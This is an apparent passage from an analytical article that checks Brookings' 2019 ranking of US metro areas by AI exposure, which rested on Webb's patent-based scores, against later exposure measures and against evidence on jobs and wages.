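San Jose, in Silicon Valley, had the highest score among the 100 largest metro areas, at 0.20. Bakersfield, California, came next at 0.19 and Greenville, South Carolina, third at 0.14. Boston ranked 44th at 0.01, New York 81st at −0.05 and McAllen, Texas, last at −0.24. Among all 388 metro areas, the factory town of Elkhart, Indiana, led with 0.43, and the beach resort of Ocean City, New Jersey, came last with −0.32.

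These numbers cover a much narrower range than the occupation scores, which run from −1.37 to 3.03 in Muro and colleagues' examples alone. Every metro area has schools, shops, hospitals and restaurants, so most of the job mix is similar everywhere, and even a large change in the rest moves the average only a little. If 10 percent of a city's jobs moved from food preparation to computing, its score would rise by 0.10 × (1.04 + 0.92), or about 0.20, which is the gap between an average metro area and San Jose.

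If the same jobs moved to production instead, the score would rise by 0.10 × (0.84 + 0.92), or about 0.18. A new software campus and a new car plant have almost the same effect on the score, so technology centers and factory towns rank side by side. The next table shows this effect in three metro areas. The shares for San Jose come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018), and those for the other two areas come from its releases that use the same categories. The rough total is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its score, across all 22 groups.

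| Occupation group | US | San Jose | Elkhart | McAllen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.0% | 12.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.8% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Production | 6.3% | 4.7% | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| Education, training and library | 6.1% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Personal care and service | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.3% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
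| Rough total from 22 groups | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Published score | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.24 |

The rough totals put the three places in the right order but understate how far they are from average, because places also specialize within each occupational group. In Elkhart, the clearest case, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 19,620 of the 45,850 production workers in a single category of assemblers and fabricators. That category made up about 15 percent of all jobs in the area, so Elkhart's lead may depend on how well Webb's method handled one or two job descriptions.

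McAllen has few factory or technology jobs and many jobs in schools and personal care. Muro and colleagues associated the bottom of the ranking with Sun Belt places that serve "the leisure class." That description fits Las Vegas and Myrtle Beach but not McAllen, where food service made up the same share of jobs as it did nationally (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018).

Bakersfield is the second most exposed large metro area because of agriculture. Farming, fishing and forestry made up 14.2 percent of its jobs, against 0.3 percent nationally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018). Multiplying 0.142 by the group's score of 1.48 gives 0.21, slightly more than Bakersfield's entire score. Although the report is about better-paid workers, these jobs were among the worst paid in the country, at an average of $11.33 an hour.

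The farming score itself is doubtful. Brookings' *Interactive*, a later article with a chart of the scores, attributes it to the overlap between AI patents and tasks such as using geospatial technology and testing soil samples. Precision agriculture technicians do those tasks, and the federal job classification counts them as science technicians, not farmworkers. Few farmworkers earning $11.33 an hour in Bakersfield are likely to do either task.

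The employer survey also excludes the self-employed and most of agriculture, apart from logging and support services for crops and livestock, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2017 OES Estimates*. Those services include contractors who supply crews to growers. Areas where farms hire through contractors, as many in California do, will therefore look more agricultural in the survey than areas where farmers work their own land or hire directly. This may help explain why Madera, Salinas and Visalia, all in California, are among the ten most exposed metro areas while no Midwestern farming center is.

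Muro and colleagues concluded that AI would affect bigger, higher-tech metro areas most, and that smaller and more rural communities were less exposed overall. But most of the metro areas at the top and bottom of the full ranking are small, because one industry can dominate a small area's economy. Only two of the ten highest-scoring metro areas, San Jose and Bakersfield, are among the 100 largest.

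In a May 2020 article on American cities, Brookings listed the corridor from Boston to Washington among the areas AI seemed ready to disrupt. There is little support for this in the scores. Washington scored 0.04 and Baltimore 0.02, but Philadelphia scored −0.02 and New York −0.05, so the corridor was close to the national average. The article's other example, Nevada, is better supported. It was among the states most exposed to automation in the January 2019 ranking but came 50th of 51 for AI (the ranking includes the District of Columbia), because its many hotel and restaurant jobs score high for automation and low for AI.

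Positions in the middle of the ranking mean very little. Seventy-six of the 100 largest metro areas scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and moving about 2.5 percent of a city's jobs from food preparation to computing would raise its score from 0.00 to 0.05. Muro and colleagues gave no margins of error, although the job shares are survey estimates. Toledo, the most exposed large metro area in January, scored 0.03 and ranked 32nd, while Austin, a technology center, scored −0.03 and ranked 72nd. Moving about 3 percent of Austin's jobs from food preparation to computing would close that gap.

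## Checking the scores against later measures and job data

Researchers can check Webb's scores against other exposure measures, to see whether they pick out the same workers, and against job data, to see whether those workers' jobs or pay have changed. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the other, because exposed workers may keep their jobs or lose them for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How the other measures work

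In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a measure based on human abilities instead of tasks. They chose ten uses of AI that were improving quickly, such as translation and image recognition, and asked 2,000 online workers which of 52 O\*NET abilities each use could help with. An occupation's score depends on how much it relies on the abilities that respondents linked to AI.

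Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built the best-known language-model measure in 2023. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 went through more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks and judged whether a large language model could halve the time each one takes without lowering quality. The usual score for an occupation is:

$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

$E_1$ is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model can speed up by itself, and $E_2$ is the share for which it would need additional software. The weight of 0.5 on $E_2$ is a judgment about how much credit to give software that may not exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call this "a choice that no data can settle." If a model could speed up three of an occupation's ten tasks alone and four more with extra software, the occupation would score 0.5. With a weight of zero it would score 0.3, and with a weight of one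 it would score 0.7.

Usage measures are based on what people ask AI systems to do. At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations with the company's model, Claude, to O\*NET tasks. A task counts only if it drew at least 100 queries and scores at least 0.5 in Eloundou's ratings. It counts more if people hand the work over to Claude than if they use Claude as an assistant. The average occupation scores 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

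Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, built a usage measure that does not depend on Eloundou's ratings. They combined 1.9 million Claude queries from one week in August 2025 with data on how people use ChatGPT at work. Because 85 percent of tasks had no Claude queries, they had to make assumptions about what AI could do. For the Claude half of the measure, they assumed AI could do 80 percent of the most common tasks and 5 percent of the tasks with no queries.

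Capability ratings tend to overstate exposure to AI, while usage records tend to understate it. Mouchel and colleagues thought Eloundou's score of 48 percent for general pediatricians might be too high. Records of Claude use probably understate exposure among lawyers, who often use specialized legal products instead.

### Whether the measures agree

Steele and Cruz plotted the measures against each other and found "very little correspondence" between Webb's scores for individual occupations and the later ones, although they gave no correlation coefficients for those comparisons. Felten's and Eloundou's measures agreed much better with each other. This is fairly good evidence that they capture something real about language models, since Felten's relies on people rating abilities and Eloundou's on GPT-4 rating tasks. The two usage measures had a correlation of 0.89, but this is weaker evidence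 because both use Claude's records.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how each measure correlates with pay, using the logarithm of each occupation's median wage:

| Measure | Correlation with pay | Occupations among the five most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, telemarketers |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
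| Septiandri and colleagues | 0.18 | Cardiovascular technologists, air traffic controllers |
| Webb | 0.27 | Marine engineers, water treatment plant operators |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Interpreters and translators, writers |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 | Genetic counselors, financial examiners |

Webb's scores rise with pay, as the 2019 report found, but only weakly. Pay accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in his scores (the squared correlation), compared with 29 percent for Felten's.

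Two measures can both show better-paid work as more exposed and still rank occupations such as engineers and teachers very differently. If pay were the only thing Webb's and Felten's scores had in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with pay, 0.27 × 0.54, or about 0.15.

Brookings has not always noted this difference. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists Webb's paper and the 2019 report with Felten's and Eloundou's work among studies that find high-income white-collar occupations most exposed. It also lists the measure by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, which has a slightly negative correlation with pay.

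Steele and Cruz attribute Webb's unusual results to what inventors patent. Robotic and scientific tools are well suited to patenting, but many products built on language models are hard to patent. Webb's scores are therefore high for physical and scientific jobs and relatively low for the rest, including office work and jobs that involve helping people.

Results from the other patent measure fit this explanation. Septiandri and colleagues used newer patents and a different matching method, yet their five most exposed occupations all involve operating technical equipment. Timing probably matters too, because Webb's patents predate large language models and Septiandri's stop at about the time ChatGPT came out. A measure using patents from 2023 onward would help show whether the problem is the age of the patents or the use of patents at all.

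A group's score also depends on how researchers average its occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe office and administrative support as significantly exposed on Webb's measure, though the group scored −0.34 in the 2019 report. They gave every occupation in a group equal weight, while the 2019 report weighted each occupation by its number of workers. A few very large clerical occupations with low scores could explain the difference.

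### What Brookings found with a newer measure

Brookings Metro returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release, using Eloundou's scores instead of Webb's. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024), which Muro co-wrote, estimated that generative AI could affect at least half of the tasks of more than 30 percent of workers, and at least a tenth of the tasks of about 85 percent. A few months later, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* applied the same scores to counties and metro areas.

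The next table compares the two rounds of results.

| | 2019 report | 2024 report and its geographic follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Education and pay | Highest for bachelor's degrees and near the 90th wage percentile | Rises with education and pay, with a dip at the very top |
| Sex | Men 0.22, women −0.06 | 36% of women and 25% of men in highly exposed occupations |
| Office and administrative support | −0.34 | Among the most exposed |
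| Factory work | 0.84 for production occupations | Among the least exposed |
| San Jose | First of 100 large metro areas | Among the most exposed |
| New York | 81st of 100 | Among the most exposed |
| Toledo | 32nd of 100 | Among the least exposed |

The finding about education and pay held, including the drop in exposure at the highest levels. Computing, engineering and business were also highly exposed both times. But the rankings of men and women reversed, as did those of clerical and factory work.

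In the 2019 scores, manual work raised men's average score and office support lowered women's. Eloundou's ratings were lower for manual work and higher for office support, so the gap between men and women reversed, even though the kinds of jobs each group held had changed little.

Kinder and colleagues were most concerned about office support. It employs nearly 19 million people, most of them women, and a language model might complete many of its tasks without human oversight. These jobs have long offered women without a degree decent pay and a chance of promotion. A later study by Brookings Metro and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, which Work Shift covered, found many exposed workers in clerical, administrative and customer service roles that are important for career mobility. Better-educated workers still face the most exposure on average, but the newer measure also puts office support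 workers near the top.

This doesn't prove that the 2019 scores for factory work were wrong. Eloundou's ratings measure what a language model could do with additional software, and they leave out robots. Webb's patents covered all kinds of machine learning, including systems that inspect or control equipment, so a production worker could reasonably score high on Webb's measure and low on Eloundou's. Kinder and colleagues' low estimate for blue-collar work also depends on there being no breakthrough in robotics.

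The low score for office support is harder to defend, because AI can now process documents and answer routine queries. The low score for education jobs has a similar problem. Steele and Cruz found that preparing lesson plans was among the most common uses of Claude, although teachers more often used it as an assistant than handed the work over.

### Technology centers without the factory towns

The geographic results changed for the same reason. San Francisco, which ranked only 22nd in 2019 according to Governing, joined New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, among the most exposed places in the newer analysis. San Jose and Seattle stayed near the top. Seattle was fifth in the 2019 ranking printed in Site Selection, and its home county had one of the higher rates in the newer analysis, at around 40 percent. Las Vegas was low, as Nevada had been in 2019.

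Manufacturing areas no longer rated as highly exposed on later measures. In 2020, Brookings wrote that the overlap between AI patents and manufacturing put large parts of the American heartland in the high-exposure category. With Eloundou's ratings, Toledo and Fort Wayne, Indiana, were among the less exposed places. By June 2026, Brookings was reporting that the most exposed workers were concentrated in Democratic-leaning areas, according to Fortune (2026).

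Differences between places are again modest. The average was 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere, with San Jose at 43 percent and Las Vegas at 31. Brookings described the San Jose and Las Vegas figures as the share of workers who could see at least half of their tasks change. Its method note describes a different calculation, which multiplies each occupation's average rating by local employment to get the exposure of the average job. If every job in a city scored 0.43, the city's average would be 43 percent, but no worker could see half of their tasks change.

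Manning and colleagues then examined which exposed workers could cope with losing a job, and this analysis produced the estimate of about 6 million vulnerable workers. Of the 37.1 million people in the top quarter of exposure, 26.5 million had an above-average ability to adapt, judged by savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local job market. This supports the 2019 argument that exposed professionals are often the workers best able to recover. But the top quarter is a relative cutoff, like the 2019 tiers, so 37.1 million is not an estimate of how many jobs AI threatens.

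The vulnerable group includes many of the country's 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants. Its share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. A government deciding where to fund retraining would get a very different list of places from this analysis than from the 2019 metro ranking.

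### Job postings from 2010 to 2018

The years before ChatGPT are the fairest test of Webb's scores, because firms were then adopting the kind of AI described in the patents he analyzed. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo studied US job postings from 2010 to 2018, using exposure measures from Webb, Felten and his co-authors, and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. According to Steele and Cruz, firms with high exposure posted more AI-related jobs while their other postings declined. Webb's measure was somewhat worse than Felten's at predicting the growth in AI postings.

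Webb's scores therefore seem to have contained some information about which firms would take up AI. Ratings from online workers did better, which counts against Webb's scores, especially since the age of the patents was not much of a disadvantage in that period. The decline in other postings hints at an effect on jobs, but a firm can also advertise fewer jobs because fewer people are leaving. The study also compares firms, so it can't confirm the 2019 rankings of workers and cities.

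Webb tested his robot and software scores, but not his AI scores, against employment and wages. The studies of generative AI described below use other exposure measures, so they test the general claim that AI affects the workers it is most able to help or replace, but not Webb's scores.

### Young workers and remote work

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP. They combined Eloundou's ratings with Claude usage data and, according to Brookings, found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. Steele and Cruz put the declines at up to 13 percent in the occupations where AI could fully automate the most tasks. In their summary of US evidence, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also give 13 percent for workers aged 22 to 25, but they report effects smaller than 1 percent in Denmark.

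According to Steele and Cruz, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. They used data on job postings and new hires in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Their explanation is that remote work, which spread shortly before generative AI did, makes it more expensive to train beginners.

The effects of remote work and generative AI are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to suit both. Lambert and Schindler found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it. In a simple regression that includes both measures, that correlation makes the margin of error on each effect about 40 percent wider than if the measures were unrelated.

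The explanations may also overlap. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Schubert in which a 10-percentage-point shift toward remote work during the pandemic predicted a later 0.4-point rise in job postings that mention AI. Firms that had written down their procedures for remote staff may have found it easier to give the same work to AI. If so, part of the effect researchers attribute to remote work could have come through AI.

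Some evidence links AI spending to job growth instead. The payment company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs followed nearly 22,000 firms and found that those spending the most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt, with good reason, that AI caused this. The heaviest spenders paid an average of only $33 per employee per month, and growing firms are likely to buy more software anyway.

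### Wages

Two studies from the second half of 2026 found changes in pay. In one, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Claude usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the asset manager Apollo. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, but they found no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, and top earners saw no significant change. If this is right, the workers with the highest exposure scores are not necessarily the ones who lose most.

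Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 and Felten's measure. They looked at how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay, and compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter:

$$\delta_S = (r_{\text{high, after}} - r_{\text{high, before}}) - (r_{\text{low, after}} - r_{\text{low, before}})$$

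Here $r$ is the percentage gain in pay from one more year of schooling, and "before" and "after" refer to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Subtracting the change in the low-exposure group removes the effect of anything that changed the value of schooling everywhere.

They estimated $\delta_S$, the change in the return to a year of schooling, at −0.55 log points (a log point is roughly one percent). The earlier return in the exposed occupations was 7.5 log points. A change of that size would cut the pay advantage of four more years of schooling from about 35 percent to 32 percent. The change appeared in the first year after the release, and a placebo test dated to the start of the pandemic showed no such change.

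An extra year of experience became more valuable for people three years into their careers and less valuable for those 25 years in. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easier to get, which raises the value of judgment learned on the job but makes some old routines obsolete. The early-career result could also reflect weaker demand for complete beginners. Earnings data cover only people who have jobs, so a change in whom firms hire could account for part of that result.

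Their finding on schooling is closer to the 2019 report than Edlich and Slok's finding on low earners, since it suggests that educated workers in exposed jobs are losing some of their advantage. It is also narrower than Webb's projection of lower wage inequality, because it concerns differences within exposed occupations rather than the overall gap between well-paid and badly paid work.

Several of these studies classify occupations with old ratings. Mouchel and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that researchers were still using Eloundou's 2023 scores to analyze employment. They re-rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs with seven newer models and adjusted the results to match Claude usage. They counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when they used Eloundou's weight of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software, but more when they counted only what AI could do without that software.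 Where the old scores put occupations in the wrong group, comparisons between high and low exposure will tend to understate whatever effect AI is having.
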